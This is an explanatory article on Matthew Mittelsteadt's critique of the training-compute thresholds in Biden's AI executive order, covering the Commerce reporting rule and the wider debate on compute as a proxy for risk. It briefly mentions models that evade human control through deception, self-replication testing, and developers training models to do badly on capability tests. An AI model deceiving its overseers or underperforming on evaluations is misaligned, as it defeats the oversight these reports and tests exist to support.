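# Matthew Mittelsteadt on compute thresholds and Biden's AI executive order

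## What the executive order required and how its compute thresholds worked

*Executive Order 14110* was a directive to US federal agencies on the development and use of artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Much of the order required agencies to write guidelines and commission studies. Section 4.2 also required private companies that trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to tell the Commerce Department about the model, its security and its safety test results.

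A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. A compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The order used training compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for the hard-to-measure risk that a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. Researchers disagree about how good a proxy it is.

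One of the sceptics is Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher with degrees in economics, public administration and cybersecurity. When the order appeared, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. His Mercatus profile, *Matt Mittelsteadt*, now lists him as a former fellow whose work included the design and measurement of AI regulation. He has since become a technology policy research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, according to his staff page there, also titled *Matt Mittelsteadt*. He also writes Digital Spirits, a newsletter on AI policy.

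### Which models and machines the order covered

Section 4.2 covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined by five conditions. Such a model trains on broad data. It generally learns by self-supervision, predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word of a text, without labels from people. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs) and is useful across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety.

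The order gives three examples of that last condition: a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; one that finds and exploits software flaws automatically across many targets; and one that evades human control through deception. A model with such capabilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

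The first four conditions are fairly easy to check. The fifth concerns what a model can do, which nobody can test until the model exists, and section 4.2 also applied to companies that were only planning to build one. A plan has a compute budget but no test results. So the order told the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to define technical conditions that would settle which models and machines fell under the reporting duties. Until the Secretary did so, three interim triggers applied:

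- any model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model that trained mainly on biological sequence data and used more than 10^23 such operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 such operations per second for training AI, if its machines stood in a single data centre and its network linked them at more than 100 gigabits per second.

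A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use to represent fractions. An integer operation is a single arithmetic step on whole numbers. The order counted both, presumably so that developers could not avoid the thresholds by switching number formats. Biological sequence data includes the genetic code of organisms and the make-up of proteins. Section 4.2 does not explain why the threshold for this data is a thousand times lower, though the order's concern with biological weapons suggests a reason.

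None of the three triggers depended on how dangerous a model was. A harmless model had to be reported if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, while a general model trained with fewer was exempt regardless of what it could do. But the order required the Secretary to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis" and allowed the Secretary to choose conditions other than compute.

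Section 4.2 uses the 10^26 figure a second time, in a provision about foreign customers. The Secretary was to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks. The interim test combined two of the triggers, so a model counted only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the cluster met the speed and networking conditions.

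### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Developers owed the government information on an ongoing basis about:

- current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, including the physical and digital security around the training process;
- who owned and held the model weights (the parameters of the finished model, which anyone who steals them can run), and how the company protected them;
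- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, together with whatever the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to copy or spread itself. The reporting provision did not require companies to run these tests, and it did not give the Commerce Department power to stop a training run or block a release.

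Owners of large clusters had to report only that they had acquired, developed or come to possess one, where it was, and how much computing power it contained. The requirement applied to individuals and organisations of any kind, whether or not they trained models.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

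A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model processes text. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one to multiply by the parameter and one to add the result to a running sum. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

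Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a sixteenth of the general threshold, so the developer would have had nothing to report. A model of the same size would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold.

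The second result depends on how operations are counted and how many parameters the model uses for each token. Counting each multiply-and-add as one operation would halve the total to 6 × 10^25, putting the model below the reporting threshold, but the Commerce Department later specified that the pair counts as two. The rule of thumb also assumes that every parameter works on every token. Many large models route each token through only part of the network, so the calculation for them should include only the parameters in use. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25, about an eighth of the threshold.

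Much smaller models can reach the biological threshold. Training a model with five billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens of sequence data takes 1.05 × 10^23 operations. Such a model seems to have been reportable under the order's wording, even though the definition of a dual-use foundation model requires tens of billions of parameters.

A cluster at the reporting limit could train a model to the general threshold within weeks. It performs at most 10^20 operations per second, so it needs at least 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the same run would take 29 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach the reporting limit.

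A cluster below the limit could still train a model above 10^26 operations if it ran long enough. At half the limit and full theoretical speed, this would take a little over 23 days. The model trigger therefore covered models that the cluster trigger would miss. The cluster trigger was of hardly any use for biological models, because a machine at the limit would reach 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes, and one a hundred times slower, far too small to report, would get there in 28 hours.

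### The Commerce rule and the revocation

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duties. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to selected AI companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law on industrial production for defence, though critics disputed whether the law gave it that power.

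A single survey could not supply information "on an ongoing basis", so the bureau published a proposed rule for a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Each quarter, companies would email the bureau to declare any qualifying training run or cluster, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After declaring something once, a company would have to keep confirming that it had nothing new to report until seven quarters had passed without activity.

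The bureau kept the order's main figures but adjusted the conditions around them.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | Same figure, for any training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same figure, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second; links above 100 Gbit/s; a single data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity"; links above 300 Gbit/s; no single-site condition |

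"Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers quote for calculations in which a chip can skip zeros. Dropping the single-site condition could have extended coverage to machines spread over several buildings. The draft also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning after the main run. The count excluded computation that a finished model uses to answer questions.

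The bureau estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. It also noted that the order's minimum threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". In September 2024, the 10^26 threshold was therefore mainly relevant to future models.

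Bullock (2024), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, described the draft in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* as a dry procedural measure that required little of companies beyond an occasional email. He thought it mattered because of the follow-up questions. The draft listed topics that the bureau had to cover but allowed it to ask about others. Companies that failed to comply would face civil or criminal penalties, which had never applied to AI companies' voluntary promises to share safety information.

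Most developers who commented on the draft wanted less demanding requirements. Anthropic asked to report twice a year and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Neither opposed compulsory reporting itself. Bullock expected an amended version of the draft to take effect unless the next administration changed course.

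Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on the day he took office, revoking a long list of Biden's orders, including the one on AI. The revocation immediately halted the requirement that leading developers share safety test results with the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

The draft rule remained pending for a while. Biden's order had instructed the Commerce Department to write it, but the department's power to collect the information came from the Defense Production Act and an earlier order delegating that power, both of which remained in force. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported in September that the department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still placed the rule at the "final rule stage". The department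 did not issue the final rule, which would have added a section 702.7 to the bureau's regulations on industry surveys. Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of those regulations.

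## Mittelsteadt's case that compute is a poor proxy for risk

A month after the Commerce Department published its draft rule, Mittelsteadt (2024) gave federal policymakers four principles for dealing with AI in his policy brief *Shaping the AI Revolution*. One was to regulate conduct, not models. A law built on that principle would have little use for a compute threshold, so his general reasons imply an objection to the order's thresholds, though he left others to spell it out. He does not discuss compute thresholds in the brief, or argue there that small models can be dangerous, that large ones can be harmless, or that 10^26 was an arbitrary figure. He also published shorter commentary, including posts on Senate AI bills in his newsletter, Digital Spirits.

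His main reason is that policies with "excessive focus on current technology are likely to be rapidly outdated". Ideas about what should be illegal change far more slowly. Fraud, theft, assault and murder have been crimes for centuries, whatever the means. He therefore wants technology-neutral laws against illicit conduct, along with investment in making society less vulnerable.

Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts robocalls. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that it also covers calls with AI-generated voices. The law applies regardless of how much compute was used to train the voice model.

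### From the principle to the threshold

Applied to the order, the argument goes roughly like this:

- Rules that focus heavily on current technology go out of date quickly.
- Shared judgements about which conduct should be illegal last much longer.
- AI changes too fast for lawmakers to predict its main problems, so they should prefer rules that last.
- A threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule that focuses on current technology.
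- Therefore, lawmakers should police harmful conduct instead of placing duties on models above a compute threshold.

Mittelsteadt asserts that technology-specific rules become outdated quickly, but gives no example of one that did. He supports the claim about conduct with his list of old crimes. He also asserts that AI's future problems are unlikely to be the ones lawmakers now expect. The brief doesn't include the statement about 10^26 or the conclusion about compute, though both are easy to infer from what he wrote.

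The list of old crimes is good evidence about those crimes but weaker evidence about conduct that a new technology makes possible. Congress passed the main federal law against computer hacking in 1986, for instance, because it could not simply rely on centuries-old ideas of trespass and theft. Mittelsteadt allows for this to some extent, since he wants agencies to tell Congress when an existing law does not fit AI.

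The order provided for regular updates, which also weakens the inference that a threshold based on "current technology" will go "out of date". The objection therefore depends on how well officials would have kept the threshold current. The department's first draft, nearly a year later, did not change it, although a year may be too short to judge.

### What "poor proxy" can mean

Someone who calls compute a poor proxy for risk may mean that compute predicts capability badly, that capability predicts harm badly, or that any fixed threshold goes out of date. These claims are independent and require different evidence.

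Many people welcomed the threshold because they thought compute predicted capability well. David Vorick, in a comment collected in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, called FLOPs "a highly valid proxy for capability", though he allowed that this could change. Mittelsteadt does not dispute the point in his brief. He comes closest in a longer guide for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which describes AI as a goal that people pursue with a "diverse and ever-evolving constellation of input technologies". On that view compute is one input among several, but it could still predict capability well, so the description alone does not count against the threshold.

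Two equally capable models can pose different risks because they can differ in their safeguards, in who has access to them and in what those people want to do. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who see real advantages in compute thresholds, grant in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that some high-compute models may pose minimal concerns and some low-compute models significant risks. They maintain that more compute generally goes with more capability and more potential risk. A measure can track risk across many models and still be wrong about a particular one.

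Mittelsteadt argues that society discovers a technology's dangers through diffusion, its spread into everyday use, and that policymakers cannot reduce those dangers before they know what they are. He rejects proposals that developers certify a model as free of risk before release, which he calls "an impossibility given the limits of laboratory testing". If he is right, regulators cannot predict a model's eventual harms from its training compute or its test results, so his argument would count against most ways of sorting models in advance.

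This argument works better for fraud or spam than for the dangers the order singled out. People can watch how scammers use a chatbot and then respond. But a great many people could die before anyone learned in this way that a model helps non-experts build biological weapons. In any case, the order asked only for test results, which can be informative without being conclusive.

The remaining claim, that a fixed number goes out of date, is the one Mittelsteadt's principle depends on. Suppose that better training methods halve the compute required for a given capability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations in the first year would take 8 × 10^25 in the second, which is below the 10^26 threshold, so its developer would no longer have to report it. Within each year, models trained with more compute could still always be more capable. Mittelsteadt can therefore reject the fixed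 threshold even if compute is an excellent proxy at any given moment.

### Why going out of date is not enough

The worry that compute thresholds will become obsolete could lead to laws about conduct, but it could equally lead to a threshold that officials revise every year, or to a trigger based on what models can do in tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also worry that rules keyed to training compute may soon be out of date. They conclude that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, and they reject regulating either particular models or particular uses.

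Mittelsteadt's principle also rules out more than his reason for it can justify. Even if a test measured exactly how dangerous a model was and never went out of date, a law based on it would still regulate models, so Mittelsteadt would presumably still prefer a law about conduct. To defend that preference, he would need another premise, such as that the people who misuse a model are responsible for the harm.

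This premise is plausible for fraud, where there is a fraudster to punish, but much less plausible for one of the order's own examples, a model that evades human control through deception. There may be no human offender, and the developers are the people best placed to prevent it. Conduct rules could cover them only by treating careless development as conduct, and someone would then have to decide which developers must take care. A compute threshold is one way to decide. Mittelsteadt's disagreement with supporters of thresholds seems to depend more on this premise than on how well compute predicts capability.

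### Arguments that belong to other people

The direct criticism of compute thresholds came from Dean Ball, a Mercatus colleague who worked with Mittelsteadt on the October brief. In spring 2024, Ball published *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calling them "a poor tool for policymakers". He starts from the premise that compute is a cost for developers. The brief's argument is about technology-specific rules in general, so Ball's view should not be read into it.

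It is unclear whether Mittelsteadt wrote *A New Executive Order Establishes Some Guideposts for AI Strategy* (2023), an early Discourse Magazine article on the order that survives as an email without a byline. Its enthusiasm for AI diffusion resembles his, but the Mercatus Center's list of his work from the following spring includes a different Discourse article and not this one. Either way, the article does not help the case against compute, because it discusses the reporting duty at some length without mentioning compute or the 10^26 figure.

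Mittelsteadt sharply criticised the Biden administration's AI rules on grounds unrelated to whether compute is a good proxy for risk. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) quotes him calling new restrictions "a potential catastrophe for public sector AI diffusion". He meant that safety rules for the government's own use of AI ignored agencies' budgets and administrative limits.

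### The category he did take apart

Mittelsteadt had examined another of the order's categories, "critical infrastructure", in March 2024. The order told the Department of Homeland Security to write AI safety guidelines for owners of this infrastructure. In *Critical Risks*, Mittelsteadt (2024) argued that the term covers far too much to support regulation. Politicians tend to use it to mean power grids, pipelines and water systems, but official policy divides it into 16 sectors that also include casinos, office buildings and perfume makers. By the government's figures, three of the sectors account for more than half of the US economy.

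He expected two problems if lawmakers built AI regulation on this category. Officials with limited budgets would have to choose which industries to focus on, and might follow their personal interests. Businesses would not know whether the rules would apply to them.

Compute thresholds do rather well by these standards. The order's thresholds covered an estimated 15 companies at most, and developers can tell before training starts whether a model will exceed them. A threshold can still pick out the wrong models, but it does so predictably and without covering much of the economy.

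Mittelsteadt also explained how the infrastructure category had become so broad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government designed it for sharing information about threats, and a broad category makes some sense for that purpose. Congress later used the same category in a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyber incidents. He thought the flawed category would probably do little damage there, partly because officials were already narrowing its scope and partly because the law dealt only with reporting. He was more worried about the effects if lawmakers attached heavier regulation to it.

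The order likewise only required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a badly chosen threshold would have given a few companies some paperwork and left the government uninformed about some models. The choice of proxy would matter far more if a later law used the threshold to decide who needed a licence to train a model.

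## His view of the reporting requirements and what he proposed instead

Mittelsteadt does not discuss the duty to report models, test results and computing clusters in his October 2024 brief or his two Mercatus papers on the government's own use of AI. He may have come closest to judging it in an article that Discourse Magazine ran four days after Biden signed the order, if he wrote it. In a signed comment a month later, he made much the same case as the article's author about draft rules for federal agencies, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that he wrote the article.

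Mittelsteadt was fairly relaxed about the reporting requirement. He thought AI did need "a degree of industry assessment", and that invoking the Defense Production Act for this purpose was neither absurd nor an abuse of power. But he would have preferred a narrower requirement, focused less on research and development and more on diffusion. That would have been a very different requirement, because a company can give early warning of a new model only by reporting on its research and development. He also worried about privacy and a chilling effect on industry, but thought neither could be judged until the government had worked out the details.

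The Commerce Department's draft rule later supplied many of those details. It would have taken so little time from so few companies that it is hard to see how it could have chilled the industry as a whole. The privacy worry is harder to dismiss, because officials could have asked follow-up questions on topics the draft did not list.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reports

Other market-oriented critics thought the reporting duty was unlawful. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, gave a House subcommittee three reasons in his testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued that the Defense Production Act exists to spur defence production, while section 4.2 would produce only filings. He also argued that the Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which was already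 considering dozens of AI bills. His third reason was that the Act is for emergencies, and he saw no emergency because the United States already led the world in AI.

The last reason is the weakest, because the Act's stated purpose is to meet defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, quoted that passage in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). She also thought Biden had exceeded the Act, but she argued more closely from its text.

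The provision Biden probably relied on lets the president collect information to administer the Act, and to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Mehra argues that this power covers only what the Act defines as national defence, which includes military and energy production, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. Presidents have mostly used the Act to obtain physical goods in a crisis, such as ventilators during Covid-19, but AI was not in short supply. She suspects that the reports were really meant to inform future regulation.

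The Discourse Magazine author answered this with a precedent from 2012, when the Obama administration used the same power to make telecommunications companies report foreign hardware as part of an effort against cyberespionage. Congress had since renewed the law twice. The precedent counts against both critics' arguments because the government wanted information for security reasons and was not trying to increase production. Mehra does not mention it in her history of the Act.

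Two of her other points also seem weak. She objects that the order targeted vague social harms such as bias and fraud. That fairly describes its opening sections, but section 4.2 covered dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. She also suggests that compliance might cost enough for courts to demand clearer authority from Congress, though she gives no figure. The department estimated that compliance would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost $2.5 million, which is trivial for firms that train the largest models.

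Mehra accepts that a president could lawfully make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, if the order responded to a specific foreign threat and tied the disclosures to concrete defence needs. She would also allow an order requiring developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter hostile uses of AI. That would demand more of companies than section 4.2, which did not require them to run tests. Her legal objection is therefore largely to Biden's justification, and a president could have addressed it by rewriting the order.

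Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question. Mittelsteadt does not raise the question in his October brief. If he wrote the Discourse article, he disagreed with both Chilson and Mehra.

### Whether reporting would grow into control

Adam Thierer, an innovation policy expert at a free-market think tank, warned that the administration seemed poised to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI", according to R Street Institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*. Thierer was talking about guidelines, but his worry also applies to reports, because officials can regulate companies more easily once they know which few train the largest models and how those models performed in tests.

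Chilson explained how voluntary guidance can gain legal force. If a company claims to follow a guideline and doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission can accuse it of deception. Courts could also use the government's testing standards to decide whether a developer was negligent.

Thierer's complaint was about burdens that might come later. The usual reply is that the duty was light, because section 4.2 made companies disclose information but did not forbid them from doing anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the entire order, concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", almost all of them from within the government. That is a good answer to complaints about the immediate burden, but it does not address Thierer's. Mowshowitz also asked what regulatory requirements might follow if policy went where the reports were likely to lead.

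The order lasted less than 15 months. In that time, the reporting requirement led to one compulsory survey and a draft rule for regular reporting, but no controls on models. That is too little time to show that Thierer was wrong.

Mittelsteadt seems to have shared Thierer's worry only in part. He conceded that the reports could inform new regulation, but expected it to concern national security because the bureau collecting the data was a security agency. Once the bureau had classified the information, consumer regulators would struggle to get it. Still, his account of how Congress reused the critical infrastructure category in a mandatory reporting law describes something close to the drift Thierer feared.

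### The rules he called a potential catastrophe

Mittelsteadt was much harsher about the rules for the government's own use of AI, but Chilson thought the order was on its "strongest legal and policy grounds" there. The two positions are compatible because a president can have the authority to impose rules on agencies and still choose bad ones.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, published draft rules two days after the order. In *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?*, Mittelsteadt (2023) told the office it was "unclear" whether its eight minimum practices for AI that affected people's safety or rights would be burdensome. He urged a light touch and a channel for junior staff to tell senior officials which rules were getting in their way. As a warning about prediction, he pointed out that the European Union had failed to foresee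 ChatGPT in its AI Act. He left this example out of his later brief on regulating conduct.

OMB issued the final rules on 28 March 2024 in a memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). Mittelsteadt responded on 9 April with a Digital Spirits post, "Binding Public Sector AI Diffusion", in which he asked whether the rules would do more harm than good. The "potential catastrophe" warning that The Federalist quoted almost certainly comes from this post. In the same passage, he wrote that the administration risked halting federal AI altogether.

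According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the memorandum required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI systems and follow minimum practices wherever AI affected safety or rights. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not meet these practices by 1 December 2024, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

That September, in *Lost in (Machine) Translation*, Mittelsteadt (2024) counted 15 new requirements on top of the existing rules for government computing. He mainly objected that central rules cannot account for context. An imperfect translation program may be riskier than a good interpreter but still very useful when no interpreter is available. The memorandum applied the minimum practices to live machine translation whenever no competent interpreter was present and the conversation directly informed an agency's decision. Even an approved system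 then needed an interpreter to monitor it continuously.

His best example is Hurricane María in 2017, when the federal disaster agency had too few Spanish speakers in Puerto Rico. Spanish-speaking residents received disproportionately less help than English speakers on the mainland. The translation rule covered conversations about disaster aid, so it could have delayed a tool that people badly needed.

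Another of his examples, the Office of Workers' Compensation Programs, does not fit. The office had not translated its website or most of its key documents, but the passage he quotes is about live interpretation, so it would not have applied. He also gives little weight to waivers, which allowed some of the case-by-case judgement he wanted.

Mittelsteadt wanted central government to replace the 15 requirements with voluntary guidance, information about threats and help with coordination between agencies. Agencies would decide how to manage the risks of particular systems. He approved of the parts of the memorandum that worked this way, such as the requirement for each agency to have an AI officer and a plan. He also thought agencies should give staff secure AI tools and training, because many staff would otherwise use less secure tools on their own.

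The catastrophe he predicted did not visibly happen. Federal use of AI has grown significantly since Trump's first term, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. But the rules hardly had time to do damage, since the Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025, four months after the compliance deadline. Although the administration was eager to speed up adoption, its replacement gives agencies similar guidance, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

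Part of his complaint has held up better. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle with AI guidance added to existing purchasing rules. It also describes the newer memorandum as more flexible and more agency-driven, which is roughly the direction Mittelsteadt recommended.

### What he proposed in October 2024

The October brief contains 11 options for Congress and the executive branch, which show what Mittelsteadt thought the government should do first. He does not present them as a replacement for section 4.2.

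The first group of proposals would have each agency review its existing statutes and announce in advance how they apply to AI. Trump ordered something similar in 2020, and only 12 per cent of agencies complied. Mittelsteadt blames the order's timing, weeks before a change of president, and the failure to put anyone in charge. This time OMB or another agency would coordinate the work, each agency's chief AI officer would carry it out, and Congress could make it compulsory if the agencies did nothing.

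The results would go into a map of regulators, which would match each agency's powers to current and likely uses of AI. Congress would get a report on gaps, overlaps and contradictions. The Commerce Department would publish the map as a tool that a small company or a group of volunteer programmers could use to look up which rules applied to them. Where an old law did not suit AI, the agency would recommend changes. This would follow the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which proposed a more flexible approval process for medical devices whose software keeps learning.

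A second group of proposals would build the government's capacity to respond. Technical agencies would report on their shortages of staff and equipment, and on internal rules that slowed them down. Congress would fund scholarships for AI students who agreed to work for the government, and prizes for tools that trace AI-generated content to the model behind it. The national database of software vulnerabilities, which had a backlog, would get more staff. Congress would also narrow the definition of critical infrastructure, by setting criteria or listing the most important organisations and sectors, so officials knew what to protect first.

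The last group is about measurement. The Census Bureau and other statistical agencies would run regular, voluntary surveys of how widely businesses use AI. Congress would also empower the AI Safety Institute, then the government's centre for AI testing, to study particular problems as they arose, such as AI-related cyberattacks or instability in financial markets. Mittelsteadt wanted these studies because the existing data was so incomplete that people misunderstood or exaggerated problems.

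### Whether the alternatives would give advance notice

The draft reporting rule would have told the government about training runs planned for the next six months. Most of Mittelsteadt's alternatives would not give such early notice. A survey of businesses can detect a model only after they start using it, and a tool that traces content to its source is useful only once the content exists. The institute's studies come closest, since researchers could ask developers about unreleased models, but the brief doesn't propose any power to make developers answer.

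Mittelsteadt might reply that preparation matters more than advance notice. A well-staffed vulnerability database helps against every new hacking tool, including those built by foreign developers who would never have reported to the US government. He also distrusted attempts to predict which risks would matter. But advance notice helps officials prepare. If they learned in spring that a much larger model was due in autumn, they could hire analysts before the new vulnerabilities arrived. He also complained about missing data, which is a reason to ask the few companies that have it.

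The Trump administration later issued an executive order, on 2 June 2026, creating a voluntary framework for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release, according to the Hoover Institution. The order says it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reported. Even so, market-oriented critics gave a warning similar to Thierer's. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* includes the concern that cooperation on cybersecurity could become "industrial policy by another name".

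This framework would fill part of the gap in Mittelsteadt's proposals while placing little burden on companies. But it gives officials less warning than a report filed before training begins, and a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

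## The case for compute thresholds and the evidence since 2023

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds but concede much of the case against them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More training compute tends to go with lower loss (a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk. Each link is imperfect, and the errors add up. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, for instance, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear chain would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

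They think this crude measure is still good enough for deciding which models to examine, as long as something better is used to decide what happens to those models afterwards.

### A first filter

Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but a compute estimate is available before training starts. An official who learns of a large training run that early can ask how the company will protect the weights from theft while there is still time to improve its security.

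The Institute for Law & AI reached much the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Compute is also fairly easy to check, because cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers. It is hard to game because cutting training compute generally produces a worse model. Capability tests are easier to game, since a developer can train a model to do badly on them.

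Large training runs are expensive, so compute thresholds spare small developers. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, compared with $7 million for 10^25. Few universities or start-ups could have crossed the order's threshold. A dollar buys about twice as much computing power every two years, though, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller companies.

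Suppose 20 models cross a threshold and only two are dangerous. A law that banned all 20 would wrongly ban 18. If the law required tests instead, the developers of those 18 would lose only some time and money, so the threshold's errors would matter much less. Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties should be, and they thought the order's reporting requirements largely followed this rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the ecological risk in detail.

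Misses do much more harm than false alarms when a compute threshold serves as a filter. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to test it, however good the tests are. The case for using the threshold this way therefore depends on regulators having another way to find such models, which the order's interim triggers did not give them.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) concluded that the existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models, pointed out that governments had never explained why they chose 10^26 or 10^25. To justify a threshold, they would have to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale. This is hard even for researchers, who can predict loss fairly well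 but often find performance on practical tasks erratic.

Defenders of thresholds cite the same unpredictability in their favor. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 operations. The Institute for Law & AI considers such jumps a reason to look closely at models larger than any tested before. Both inferences seem sound, because unpredictability makes a particular number hard to defend but is also a good reason to watch the largest models of the day.

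Hooker also argued that small models were overtaking large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best scores by models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years. Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and the equally small Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. BLOOM's developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.9 × 10^23 operations. Meta trained the smaller Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The Falcon comparison is stronger evidence, since Falcon took about five times as much compute as the small model that beat it.

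Her other objections are about what to count. A developer could avoid the order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences to just under half the training data. A product might combine several models that each fall below the threshold. Two models with the same training compute also count as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one reset every year to cover roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked by an index of several measures. This would keep the threshold up to date, but developers could not know in advance whether their model would qualify, because that would depend on everyone else's models, and any test scores in the index would be available only after training. Her index would be better for choosing finished models to audit than for giving officials early notice.

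Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They are open to a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model. Both they and Hooker think compute is a crude measure that needs updating and should not be used alone. They mainly disagree about whether it is good enough to use first.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

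Training methods keep improving, so developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, says models become three times cheaper to develop each year because of better techniques and data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3, the next best open model.

At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. The threshold would have had to fall 27-fold to still cover it, which supports Mittelsteadt's worry about rules going out of date. Heim and Koessler see this rate as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because society may have learned to cope with an old capability and a much lower threshold would burden start-ups and universities.

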